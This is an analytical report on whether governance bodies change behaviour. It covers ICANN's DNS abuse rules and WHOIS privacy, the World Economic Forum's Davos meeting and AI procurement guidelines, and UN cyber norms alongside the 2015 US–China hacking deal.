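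Companies under a common contract still behave very differently, which the averages do not show. Among registrars with at least 50 reported names, most acted on fewer than 10% of reports within a day, while a few improved greatly. The .top registry raised its rate of action within 24 hours by 45% after September 2024, which supports ICANN's account of the notice of breach.

### Did phishing fall?

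The clauses exist to reduce crime, and phishing is the form with the most data. Neither of the main counts shows a fall.

| Source | Period | Phishing attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interisle | May 2023 to April 2024 | just under 1.9 million |
| Interisle | May 2024 to April 2025 | 1.96 million |
| Interisle | May 2025 to April 2026 | 4.25 million |
| APWG | 2024 | 3.76 million |
| APWG | 2025 | 3.8 million |
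| APWG | January to June 2026 | 2.04 million |

Interisle's first figure comes from the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape Studies* and covers almost exactly the year before the clauses. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports from its members and the public, counted more phishing attacks in June 2026 than in any month since April 2023, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026).

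Interisle's phishing figure more than doubled in the last year, while APWG recorded almost no change in 2025. The Cybercrime Information Center had 958,855 phishing reports for February to April 2025 and 1,917,635 for the next three months. A jump that sudden can come from a new data source or fuller reporting as well as from more crime, so phishing itself may not have doubled.

The choice of data also determines whether malicious registrations appear to have grown faster or more slowly after the clauses arrived. Maroofi and Yousefi (2025), who run a blocklist service, compare estimates from Interisle and NetBeacon. The two groups use similar methods, but Interisle draws on one more blocklist. Its estimate of maliciously registered names grew 21% from 2023 to 2024 and 36% from 2024 to 2025. NetBeacon's estimate, comparing each July with the one before, grew 61% and then 8%.

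Rising phishing totals don't prove that the clauses failed, since phishing might have risen further without them. But a criminal who loses one name can buy another in minutes. If most of the harm from a phishing name happens within hours, even a registrar that always acted the next day would act too late to protect most victims.

Stopping criminals from buying names in bulk might do more. Strutt and Piscitello (2026) estimate in Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* that attackers registered about three quarters of phishing names themselves, and that the rest belonged to people whose sites had been hacked. Interisle told ICANN's government committee that it had classified 88% of the names at one registrar as malicious, and blamed distorted incentives. Criminals buy millions of names a year, and competition has pushed down prices and margins, so a registrar that turns them away loses some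 of its best customers.

Not everyone accepts Interisle's labels. In June 2026 a participant on an ICANN mailing list objected that calling a domain name malicious because it is on a blocklist relies on hearsay. The objection matters more for a rule that would let registrars suspend names because they appear on a blocklist than for the general trend.

### Public records of ownership

For most of ICANN's history, anyone could look up who had registered a generic domain name. ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish the owner's name and postal address, and the contact details of the people who managed the name, through a service called WHOIS. Police, trademark lawyers and security researchers relied on it, but spammers and stalkers used it too. Registrars sold privacy services to customers who wanted their details hidden.

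By 2003, European data protection authorities were warning that publishing private individuals' addresses in WHOIS conflicted with EU law. ICANN set up a series of working groups. Trademark owners and police wanted the records open, privacy advocates wanted them closed, and no proposal won enough support to replace the existing rule. A group that began work on a successor to WHOIS in 2016 was still arguing two years later.

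The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then ended the deadlock. It applied from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. On 17 May ICANN's board adopted a temporary rule that let registrars hide most personal details, and within weeks much of the public record was blank. The law covered people in Europe, but ICANN's rule let companies hide details for customers everywhere, and many did, so ICANN's contracts helped spread the law's effects worldwide.

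The threat of losing ICANN accreditation kept WHOIS public for years, but registrars were more afraid of fines under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. When the German registrar EPAG stopped collecting some contact details because it thought the GDPR forbade it, ICANN sued, and a court in Bonn refused to order EPAG to resume.

ICANN took far longer to replace the temporary rule. Its permanent policy on registration data came into force on 21 August 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply. ICANN's staff say many of the policy's obligations follow those in the temporary rule.

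Police and trademark owners still needed a way to see the hidden records. In 2020 a GNSO working group proposed a central system that would receive requests, check who was asking and pass them to the right company. ICANN's staff estimated in 2022 that it might cost $14 million to $107 million a year to run, depending on how many people used it. The board did not go ahead with the system, and in November 2023 ICANN started a simpler pilot that forwards requests to participating registrars, which decide whether to release the records.

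By February 2026, eight years after the records closed, each company was still separately responsible for disclosing data. The 2025 policy requires every registry and registrar to publish instructions for requesting hidden data, consider each proper request on its merits and give specific reasons for a refusal. Between September 2025 and January 2026, ICANN received 62 complaints about these requirements and opened 24 investigations. In 21 of the investigations, staff had been unable to find the company's instructions.

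The rules also leave a gap for customers of proxy services. The service registers the name on the customer's behalf and counts as its owner. Because the service's details are public, the duty to disclose does not cover the customer.

### Slowness and industry influence

Governments have pressed ICANN for years to do more about DNS abuse. In October 2020, their committee said there was broad support for concrete steps. The new clauses took effect three and a half years later, and the governments called them only a first step.

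Critics see the companies' influence in the proposals ICANN rejected. An outside review team on security made 63 recommendations in January 2021, and by March 2024 the board had rejected 38 of them. According to ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, the rejected recommendations included publishing the names of the registries and registrars that contributed most to abuse, giving companies 30 days to bring their share of abusive names below a threshold, and putting abuse and security experts on the team that negotiates the contracts.

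For a while, ICANN didn't restrict bulk registration of domain names either. In 2023 its compliance staff told the council that no contract limited bulk registrations and that the staff collected no data on them. A council team then concluded that the subject wasn't ready for policymaking, partly because there was no agreed definition of bulk registration.

ICANN's defenders answer that it works by contract and so can't simply impose terms. The governments themselves acknowledged the procedural grounds for the board's rejections in 2021. A slow process also protects users as well as companies. If a registrar wrongly suspends a domain name, its owner may lose their website and email together, a point non-commercial users have pressed in the current policy work. The industry doesn't always resist new rules, either. NetBeacon, which a registry founded, proposed the one ICANN is now working on.

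That rule, on associated domains, would require a registrar that confirms one phishing name to check the customer's other names as well. At present the registrar can suspend that name and leave alone 500 others that the same customer bought that day. Governments asked for the change in June 2025, and the council voted that December to start work on it. After non-commercial users raised concerns, the council had the working group's terms of reference revised. The group first met in March 2026 and had held 12 meetings by late May. Its draft direction at that point was for registrars to make "reasonable" checks and to start them "promptly", with no fixed deadline, so ICANN's compliance staff may end up arguing over the word "promptly", as with the 2024 clauses.

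ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) shows that staff classed 93.8% of the complaints they received in April 2026 as invalid, and even invalid complaints take time to review. ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) proposes choosing companies for review by their abuse indicators instead of waiting for complaints. Staff would then check whether reported names went offline faster over the next two quarters. If they measured a baseline first, this would be a better test of behaviour than any figures ICANN has published so far.

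The working group aims to publish its initial report by February 2027. A final report, votes by the council and the board, and a period for companies to adapt would follow. The council postponed a second process, on limiting new customers' access to bulk-buying tools, until the first has made progress. Governments had wanted enforceable rules on both before ICANN added more domain endings. WIPO expected companies to be able to apply for new endings from April to August 2026.

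## Has the World Economic Forum changed what governments and firms do?

The WEF has no contracts like ICANN's, so it has to persuade people. Researchers have found no sign that attending its annual meeting in Davos raises a company's share price, though attending companies score slightly better on social responsibility. Governments have adopted WEF guidance on buying AI, but there is little evidence that officials buy differently because of it. The largest results credited to Davos are two vaccine organisations, and both relied mainly on money from elsewhere.

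### What companies gain from Davos

In *Is Davos More Than a Boondoggle?*, Fuchs, Leue and Rose (2025) tested whether companies benefit from attending the Davos meeting. They matched attendance lists for 2009 to 2018, covering 11,007 people from 4,910 organisations, to the companies in a world share index. Of the companies in the index, 516 attended at least once. These were about 19% of the companies but 42% of the index's value, so a simple comparison of attendees with the rest would largely compare big companies with smaller ones.

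Fuchs and colleagues instead compared each company with itself, in years when it sent someone and years when it did not. In simplified form, their equation is:

return = β × attended + company effect + sector-year effect + country-year effect + error

"Attended" equals 1 if the company sent at least one delegate that year and 0 otherwise. The company effect accounts for whatever stays the same about a company, such as its history. The sector-year and country-year effects account for good and bad years shared by, say, all banks or all Japanese companies. β is then the average difference between a company's returns in its Davos years and in its other years.

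They estimated β at minus 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, so they could not distinguish it from zero. They also found no gain when they counted delegates, looked only at emerging economies or followed share prices for ten trading days after each meeting began. During the meetings, shares in attending companies did about 0.2% worse than those in other companies.

With that margin of error, the true effect on annual returns could be anything from a loss of about 4.4 percentage points to a gain of about 1.4. This rules out a large benefit, but the test cannot detect a small gain that would still be worth the cost of membership. For a company worth $10 billion, a gain of a tenth of a point would be $10 million, while the most expensive membership costs 600,000 Swiss francs a year plus a fee for each delegate, according to the study.

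Credit ratings gave a similar result. Attendance made no general difference, but first-time attendees were rated 0.14 of a step higher on a 21-step scale. Their ratings were already higher at the end of the previous year, a few weeks before the meeting. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that news of the guest list had got out. Companies may also join when their fortunes are improving.

The clearest gain was in a commercial index that scores companies' environmental, social and governance performance from 0 to 100. In years when a company attended, its social score was 1.7 points higher, with the largest gain in the human rights component. Its environmental and governance scores did not change significantly. Before their first visit, attendees' social scores had not been rising faster than those of other companies, which makes it less likely that the WEF simply attracted companies that were already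 improving.

The gain is small, about 7% of a standard deviation, and scores of this kind depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves. A company could raise its score by writing a human rights policy without treating anyone differently. A new chief executive might also decide to go to Davos and publish such policies in the same year, and the company effect would not control for that. Even so, this is better evidence of changed conduct than exists for most voluntary forums.

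The study cannot show whether Davos changes government policy, because it measures only companies. If a minister cut a tax because of a meeting at Davos, every company in the country would benefit, including those that did not attend. The country-year effect would absorb the change, and β would still be zero.

### Guidelines for buying AI

The WEF's work on public procurement, the process by which governments choose and pay suppliers, is a better place to look for effects on policy. In 2019 it worked with the UK government's Office for AI and the companies Deloitte, Salesforce and Splunk to write guidance for officials buying AI. They consulted procurement specialists, academics and civil society over ten months, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines* (2019). The first version came out that September, and Computer Weekly's *Government launches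 guidelines for AI procurement* reported that a British pilot would start in the autumn.

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) came out the following June and list ten considerations for buyers. They advise officials to check that they have usable data before inviting bids, describe the problem instead of specifying a solution, assess the risks, and avoid systems that they cannot explain or that tie them to one supplier. The guidelines are advice to central departments, which face no penalty for ignoring them. Other public bodies "may also follow" them.

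The British government adopted the guidelines. It runs a purchasing system through which public bodies invite bids from approved AI suppliers, and the Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states that the system complies with them. In November 2025 officials extended the system to February 2029. The Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* lists the guidelines as a key publication for buyers, and the UK government's *PPN 017* (2025), a notice to all central departments, lists them as joint guidance with the WEF.

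It is hard to find a purchase that went differently because of the World Economic Forum's guidelines on buying AI. Teams from the Food Standards Agency and the business department took part in the pilot, according to the Forum's *Pilot*. The Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, a toolkit for governments everywhere, gives a fuller British example from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which supervises the garages that test cars for safety. The agency's suppliers built a model that ranked garages by the risk that they were testing badly, and examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits halved. The toolkit presents this as a successful use of guidelines, but the agency had not asked for AI and only learned what it could do from the suppliers' bids, so it can hardly have set out to follow guidance on buying AI.

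Later reviews show that practice was far from the advice. The table compares four of the recommendations with evidence from *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the members of Parliament who examine public spending.

| Advice to buyers in 2020 | Evidence to the committee in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Be open about the tools, data and algorithms | Public bodies had published only 33 records on the official transparency site by January 2025 |
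| Share lessons across government | No systematic way to collect and pass on the results of pilots |
| Avoid dependence on one supplier | Witnesses still warned of lock-in and of a few large companies dominating the market |
| Build teams with a mix of skills | 70% of surveyed bodies had difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills |

Despite these problems, the guidelines may have had some effect, since practice might have been worse without them. There were also few purchases to influence at first. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37% of the bodies it surveyed had deployed any AI, with 74 uses between them. But the table suggests why advice alone achieved little. A department that can't hire data scientists can't assemble the team the guidelines describe.

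Local councils have had less help. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024), a review of 16 laws, policies and guidance documents, concluded that councils lacked a clear account of how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents used more than 50 terms for benefits to society, often without defining them. The University of Bristol's *Think before you B (AI), structured decision-making for AI public buyers* also found existing guidance too abstract to apply easily.

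The government has added newer advice without dropping the guidelines. It published its AI Playbook in 2025, though Bird & Bird's *An “AI Playbook for the UK Government” has been released* questions whether one playbook can suit public bodies that differ so much in size and skills. By March 2025 the government had also promised a new framework for buying AI. In June 2026 it asked departments to help shape the AI market instead of simply choosing the strongest or cheapest bidder, according to Tussell's *PPN 025 explained* (2026). The WEF had argued that governments could use their buying power to shape the market, but the 2026 policy is based on national security.

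Britain would probably have written similar procurement guidelines without the WEF. It had already published a data ethics framework and a general guide to AI, and several of its own agencies helped to write the procurement guidelines. The WEF added a version that other governments could copy.

### The pilots abroad

Bahrain announced in July 2019 that it would pilot the guidelines, according to the Bahrain Economic Development Board's *Bahrain and UK first in the world to pilot new artificial intelligence* (2019). The National's *Bahrain readies for AI boom with World Economic Forum* reports that a workshop for Bahraini officials followed. The Government of Bahrain's *Artificial intelligence* page now offers a 20-page national version, written with the WEF, but gives no example of a purchase made under it. Bahrain has therefore taken up the guidelines, but these sources don't show whether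 doing so changed the government's behaviour.

The clearest change in procedure came in Dubai. The emirate's electricity and water authority wanted a chatbot that senior managers could ask for performance figures. Choosing a supplier took five months, which its staff thought too long. The authority then worked with the WEF and the Dubai Future Foundation to create a separate procedure for buying AI, with a senior committee to judge bids, standard documents and a list of approved suppliers. The authority had also helped to devise the guidelines, so it was an especially willing participant. The toolkit does not report whether later purchases were faster or better. An approved list may also make it harder for new companies to compete, although the guidelines were meant to encourage them to do so.

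The guidelines would have warned India's patent office against a mistake it made in a tender. The office asked bidders for models that were 75% accurate, but did not define accuracy or supply data for training and testing them. It dropped the requirement after bidders complained.

Two public bodies in São Paulo tried parts of the toolkit in 2021. The metro operator, which wanted software to spot track faults in camera images, carried out a structured check of the harm the system might do and appointed independent specialists to examine the risks. The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) describes this check as Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment. The city's largest hospital complex used the toolkit while connecting more than 60 computer systems, and reorganised some departments. The metro's assessment is a real change in conduct, but Brazil's national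 AI strategy had already recommended such assessments, so the WEF's team probably deserves credit for getting one done rather than for the idea.

The Brazilian paper, co-written with the state government and published two years after the toolkit, reports that pilots had also taken place in Britain, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and India. It says more evidence was needed to show that procurement could make the market for AI safer, and proposes a common set of indicators for judging pilots.

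It also reports that public bodies had built at least 33 of the 44 AI tools in use in Brazil's public sector. Another five came from partnerships with universities and research institutes, so commercial suppliers accounted for at most six. American federal agencies had also built more than half of the AI tools in a similar count. Procurement guidance can therefore have only a limited effect, because advice on choosing a supplier does not apply to tools that public bodies build themselves.

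### Drones, cybercrime and AI governance

In 2018, Rwanda adopted drone rules that it had developed with the WEF. The regulator sets the level of safety a flight must reach, and the operator shows how it will reach it. This suits a new technology better than a fixed list of permitted aircraft. But the American company Zipline had been flying blood to Rwandan hospitals under a government contract since October 2016. Rwanda had taken its biggest step toward using drones before it adopted the rules, which mainly made it easier for other operators to follow Zipline.

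The Cybercrime Atlas, which the WEF hosts, has come closer to changing what the authorities do. Investigators from companies including Fortinet and Microsoft pool public information about criminal groups and pass it to police. Interpol named the Atlas among its private partners in two operations against cybercrime in Africa, which led to 1,006 arrests in 2024 and 1,209 in 2025. Other security companies supplied information directly to both operations, and some had worked with Interpol for years. Counting the investigations that began with a lead from the Atlas would measure its contribution better than counting arrests.

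The AI Governance Alliance, which the WEF founded in 2023, has mostly produced publications. It brought AI developers together with officials and academics, and published its first papers on responsible development and regulation in January 2024. By then several of its largest members had already made safety pledges to governments, so if those companies later behaved more carefully, it would be very hard to tell whether the alliance had contributed.

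### Gavi and CEPI

Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics, both launched publicly at Davos. In Pacific Standard's *Does Davos Actually Do Anything?*, John McArthur, a development economist who regularly attends Davos, said Gavi had been central to reducing child deaths worldwide. Even a small share of the credit for that would outweigh everything else in the WEF's record.

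The World Economic Forum seems to have contributed little to the creation of Gavi, the vaccine alliance launched at Davos in January 2000. UN agencies, the World Bank and vaccine makers had been negotiating a new alliance through 1999, after an earlier vaccine partnership faltered. The Gates Foundation, which Oxford University Press' *Do events like Davos really make a difference?* says "bankrolled" Gavi, had promised $750 million over five years before the launch. The launch brought publicity and perhaps a deadline, but Gavi would almost certainly have started anyway, because the partners and the money were already in place.

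The WEF has a better claim to have influenced the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which it co-founded. In 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, three scientists proposed a global fund for vaccines that companies had no commercial reason to develop. Funders and drug companies discussed the idea at Davos in January 2016, and CEPI launched there a year later with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. The fund needed governments, charities and rival drug companies to agree on terms, and Davos was one of the few places where their leaders would all be present. They could still have met elsewhere, and the proposal had a wealthy backer from the start because one of the three scientists, Jeremy Farrar, ran Wellcome. Meeting at Davos may have saved some months, which matters because CEPI was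 funding work on Covid vaccines by January 2020.

Gavi still depends on its donors. In June 2025 it sought $11.9 billion for its next five years and received pledges of just over $9 billion, after the United States announced that it would stop contributing.

### Who sets the agenda

The WEF might also influence governments by changing which solutions seem natural. Markus Giesler and Ela Veresiu argued this in a 2014 study of the "responsible consumer", someone who accepts a personal duty to protect the environment, their health and society through what they buy. They interviewed participants and read the WEF's reports and press releases over eight years. Giesler told Pacific Standard that Davos had shifted attention from regulating companies to individual shoppers' choices, and he and Veresiu concluded in the study that governments eventually changed policy to match.

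If the study is right, this influence is larger than that of any WEF project, and it suits the companies that pay for the meeting, because shoppers' choices cost them less than regulation. But the idea of responsible shopping is older than the study suggests. By the late 1980s, shops in Europe were already selling fair-trade coffee and guides to green shopping. Giesler also said that the forum shifts its focus to whichever issue is prominent, which makes it sound more like a follower. Interviews at Davos can show that participants preferred personal morality to political reform, but tracing a change in policy to that preference would require evidence from inside the governments. More plausibly, the WEF gave prestige to an existing idea.

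A more direct criticism is about who attends. Steven Strauss, a visiting professor at Princeton when Pacific Standard interviewed him, worried that heads of banks meet leading politicians at the forum while regulators and civil servants are absent. Nearly two-thirds of the organisations in the attendance data collected by Fuchs and colleagues were businesses. Hoffman (2026), in *Is 2026 the year the Davos consensus finally gets it right?*, thinks it fair to call the WEF opaque about its revenue, but thinks its 

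worse fault is that Davos has consistently misjudged where the world is heading.

The AI procurement guidelines show how corporate partners might influence an agenda. The project's name, "Unlocking public sector AI", implied that governments should use more of it, and its corporate partners sold software or advice to governments. Yet the guidelines also warn against dependence on one supplier, encourage bids from small companies and advise buyers to stay open to solutions without AI, none of which favours large suppliers. This suggests that the companies influenced the project's aim more than its advice, though the British government also wanted to expand the use of AI.

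The WEF's case for involving companies starts from a failure of governments. Its founder, Klaus Schwab, argued in 2008 that the world lacked effective global leadership, and that companies' growing influence on communities and the environment gave them a duty to help. The WEF describes its work as entrepreneurship "in the global public interest". It also invites critics, and usually lets officials and campaigners attend for free. The head of Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity that had once criticised the forum from outside, co-chaired the 2015 meeting. Including these groups addresses the complaint that only companies are present, but not the concern about companies funding the forum.

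*Davos post-Schwab* (Dektar, 2026) describes a new period for the WEF after more than five decades under its founder, Schwab. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, was interim co-head in January 2026. He proposed moving the annual meeting to a city such as Detroit or Dublin so that the WEF would listen in the places "where the modern world is actually built", according to QOSHE's *Does Davos calm the polycrisis, or make it worse?* (2026). A new location might bring in different voices, but companies would still pay for the meeting.

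## Have UN talks on cyber operations and autonomous weapons restrained states?

UN talks on cyber operations have changed what governments say about hacking more than what they do. In 2015 experts from 20 countries agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, but hackers working for governments have done so since. The United States and China made a narrower deal that year, under the threat of American sanctions. Measured Chinese hacking of companies fell around that time, but the fall began before the deal and did not last. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have produced no binding rule, while armed forces have bought and used increasingly autonomous weapons.

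### Two decades of cyber talks

Russia raised cyber security in the General Assembly in 1998. Expert groups took up the subject in 2004, and working groups open to every member state followed from 2019.

| Talks | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2004–05 | 15 | No report |
| Experts, 2009–10 | 15 | Short report calling for more dialogue |
| Experts, 2012–13 | 15 | Agreement that international law applies to cyberspace |
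| Experts, 2014–15 | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| Experts, 2016–17 | 25 | No report |
| Experts, 2019–21 | 25 | Guidance on how to apply each norm |
| Open working group, 2019–21 | Any state | Report reaffirming the norms |
| Open working group, 2021–25 | Any state | Directory of emergency contacts; a permanent body |

The UN expert group's 2015 report was the high point of the cyber talks. Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) calls it a breakthrough by experts from countries including the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. The next group failed because its members could not agree on how the law of self-defence and armed conflict applies to cyber attacks. The American expert accused some members of wanting to avoid the question, and Cuba's expert objected that the draft would legitimise military responses. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival bodies,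 an expert group backed by the United States and an open working group backed by Russia. Both adopted reports by consensus in 2021.

The second working group finished in July 2025. Its members accepted the existing norms, added no new ones and agreed to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* describes the consensus as a breakthrough, given how deeply states disagree, but finds that negotiators weakened the language on putting the norms into practice. The talks also produced a directory, running since May 2024, of diplomats and technical staff whom other governments can call during a cyber incident.

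The Global Mechanism held its first full session from 20 to 24 July 2026. It works in five-year cycles and, like the earlier groups, decides by consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that permanence removes a source of pressure to agree, since earlier groups reached agreement partly because their mandates were about to expire. The new body also inherits a dispute between Russia and others, who still want a binding treaty, and Western governments, who want states to apply existing norms.

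States blocked 50 of the 92 companies, charities and research bodies that applied to take part in the Mechanism. Any one state can block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of those excluded run networks or respond to attacks, so they could have told diplomats what hackers were doing. Canada and Chile, with the support of 42 states, had proposed making objections public and settling disputes over access by majority vote, but other governments refused.

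### The norm on critical infrastructure

Under paragraph 13(f) of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its use in serving the public. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot easily do without, such as electricity, water, hospitals and banking.

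Each part of that sentence gives a government room to argue. If malware spreads beyond its target, the attacker can deny having intended the damage. If a criminal gang did the work, its government can deny knowing about it. Hackers who enter a power company's network and leave hidden code have damaged nothing yet, although the code could let them cut the power later. The United Nations experts also left each state to decide which of its own systems are critical. In their 2021 guidance, they gave examples, including energy, water, health care and elections, and stressed that states could add others.

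The reference to international law weakens the norm most. In the same report, the experts wrote that norms do not prohibit anything that is otherwise lawful. A government can therefore carry out any operation it believes is legal and still claim to respect the norm, and it already had a reason before 2015 to refrain from operations it knew were illegal. On paper, the norm required almost nothing beyond existing obligations, which is what Downs and colleagues mean by a shallow agreement.

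The norm could still have been useful, because states disagreed about how the law applied to hacking and could learn from the norm which targets others would treat as off limits. American officials had promoted it as a rule for peacetime, since the law of armed conflict governs attacks during a war, but the word "peacetime" does not appear in the norm.

### Operations before and after 2015

If the norm restrained states, attacks on infrastructure should have become rarer or milder after 2015. The best-known cases give no sign of that.

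| Date | Target | Result | Blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Estonian banks, media and government | Online banking unavailable; no physical damage | Russia, by Estonian officials |
| Found in 2010 | Iranian uranium plant | Centrifuges destroyed | United States and Israel, by press reports |
| 2012 | Saudi Aramco, an oil company | Tens of thousands of computers wiped | Iran, by American officials |
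| December 2015 | Ukrainian electricity companies | About 225,000 customers lost power | Russian military intelligence, by US prosecutors |
| June 2017 | Ukrainian firms, then firms worldwide (NotPetya) | Damage put at $10 billion | Russia, by the United States, Britain and others |
| April 2020 | Israeli water systems | No outage | Iran, by press reports |
| February 2022 | Viasat, a satellite company | Modems disabled in Ukraine and across Europe | Russia, by the EU, Britain and the United States |
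| Disclosed in 2023–24 | American utilities and transport (Volt Typhoon) | Long-term access; no damage reported | China, by American agencies |

Russia had an expert in the 2015 group. The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015, in a resolution that the Cyber Policy Portal records as unanimous. On the same day, attackers cut off power in western Ukraine. Russia denies responsibility, and it also denied being a party to the armed conflict with Ukraine that its defenders could cite in its defence.

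Other powers have also prepared attacks on infrastructure. American officials told The New York Times in 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that planting malware in an adversary's power, transport and water systems is evidently widespread, and that states have often broken the norms. Meyer advises ICT4Peace, a Swiss group that has taken part in the UN process from the start and wants it to succeed, so this criticism carries more weight.

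A list of famous cases can mislead, because failed or secret operations leave no record, and nobody can reliably count every attack. Kastelic (2021), in *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives several reasons: countries define critical infrastructure differently, many victims never detect an attack, and others keep it secret. IBM counted more incidents affecting industrial control systems in 2019 than in the previous three years combined, while the security company Kaspersky found that the share of such computers under attack fell in the second half of that year. Both may be right, since they measured different things.

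EuRepoC, a European research group, keeps one of the fullest public databases of politically significant cyber operations. Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, counted 224 operations in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a quarterly average of 186. But the group began recording attacks on critical infrastructure systematically only in March 2023, which accounts for part of the rise and means its figures cannot show whether such attacks became more or less common after 2015. For the European Union, EuRepoC's *Between Solidarity and Subsidiarity* (2026) found slightly fewer separate operations in 2025 but more organisations affected.

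States that endorse the norms do not seem to be more careful than other states either. *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?* (2020) used data on 29 countries to test whether states with more cyber power, or a record of using it, were less willing to cooperate on agreements and norms. The data supported neither idea, though the sample is so small that this is weak evidence.

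No state is known to have killed large numbers of people through a cyber attack or shut down a rival's national grid in peacetime. The norms may have contributed to this restraint, but fear of retaliation could also explain it, as could the difficulty of such attacks, which take months to prepare and may fail. States also held back from attacks on that scale before 2015, so the norms cannot explain much of the restraint.

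### What governments say

The UN talks have had a clearer effect on how governments explain their conduct and accuse others. Fifteen governments set out their views on how international law applies to cyber operations in a UN collection published in 2021, and more than 30 have now published such views. They still disagree on basic points, such as whether hacking into another state's systems can violate its sovereignty. France holds that it can, whereas Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law contains no specific rule on this for cyberspace. But when a state's hackers are caught, other governments can quote its own statement against it.

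Governments also cite the norms when they name an attacker. In May 2025 the Czech government blamed a group linked to China's security ministry for breaking into a foreign ministry network, and called the operation a breach of the norms that UN members had endorsed. But public accusations were becoming common before the norms. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking and blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures. Better detection and a change in American policy probably explain most of the growth in accusations. The norms gave smaller countries terms for condemning an operation without having to prove it was illegal.

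Governments have done the most to implement the norms on protecting themselves. interface's *How the EU implements the UN cyber norms* finds that the EU's implementation is strongest where laws create duties and give someone the power to enforce them. These laws require energy companies and hospitals to secure their networks. The EU had its own reasons to pass them, and they do not restrict what a member state's intelligence service may do abroad.

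### The deal between the United States and China

None of the eleven norms mentions stealing trade secrets. The United States had wanted a rule against it and got one from China directly, three months after the experts finished their report.

Washington had put pressure on Beijing first. In May 2014 prosecutors charged the five Chinese officers with stealing from American companies, including US Steel and the nuclear firm Westinghouse. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that profit from cyber theft. By the end of August, newspapers reported that officials had a list of Chinese targets ready. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September and sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets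 to give its companies a commercial advantage. The deal did not cover spying for national security.

The best measurement of what followed comes from the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or otherwise working for Chinese state interests. It had recorded 262 break-ins by these groups since early 2013. By mid-2016, break-ins were about 90% less frequent than two years earlier.

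The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. The indictments could have, since they came just before. FireEye's suggested causes were the American measures, the publicity that researchers had given to Chinese hacking, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. Xi's campaign against corruption also gave officers who had been stealing secrets for private clients a reason to stop. Each of these would have reduced the number of crude break-ins by military units even if China had promised Washington nothing.

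The number of recorded break-ins may also have fallen further than the theft did. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and China was moving the work from the army to its Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to catch. One group broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, so a single intrusion gave it access to many clients. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the deal.

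In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. He said that hacking had dropped markedly after 2015 but that China's behaviour had worsened over the previous year. The next month prosecutors charged two members of the group that had attacked the computer management firms. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and a new threat of sanctions would have added little to the tariffs China already faced.

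Even on a cautious reading, the bilateral deal has a better record than the UN norm. Conduct changed measurably after the deal, and an American official who had no reason to flatter China confirmed it. The deal had one clear prohibition, two parties who could watch each other, and a penalty that one of them had prepared in advance. The threat of that penalty probably had more effect than the wording, and the timing fits that view, because hacking fell as American pressure grew. The UN norm on infrastructure came with no such threat. When the United States and the EU imposed sanctions over attacks like NotPetya, they acted after the damage and under their own laws.

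### Proposals from outside governments

Companies and researchers have tried to fill gaps in the UN texts. Volunteers at the Internet Governance Forum identified 22 international agreements that contain voluntary cyber norms, some among governments and others among companies or mixed groups. The largest mixed agreement is the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched at the forum's 2018 meeting in Paris.

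Several of the Paris Call's nine principles, such as those against interfering in elections, stealing trade secrets and letting companies hack back at their attackers, go beyond the UN norms. Microsoft and other companies supported it from the start, along with more than 50 states. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China never have. Supporters do not have to report on what they have done, and nobody checks. Companies may have gained a say in a debate previously limited to diplomats, but the states whose conduct the text was meant to change mostly stayed away.

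The idea that states should treat the internet's "public core" as off limits came from outside government and reached official texts. The Dutch scholar Dennis Broeders proposed it in 2015. The public core is the set of shared systems on which every user depends, such as the domain name system and the protocols that route traffic. In November 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and experts that the Dutch government helped to fund, turned the proposal into a norm. It called on states and others not to intentionally and substantially damage the "general availability or integrity" of the public core.

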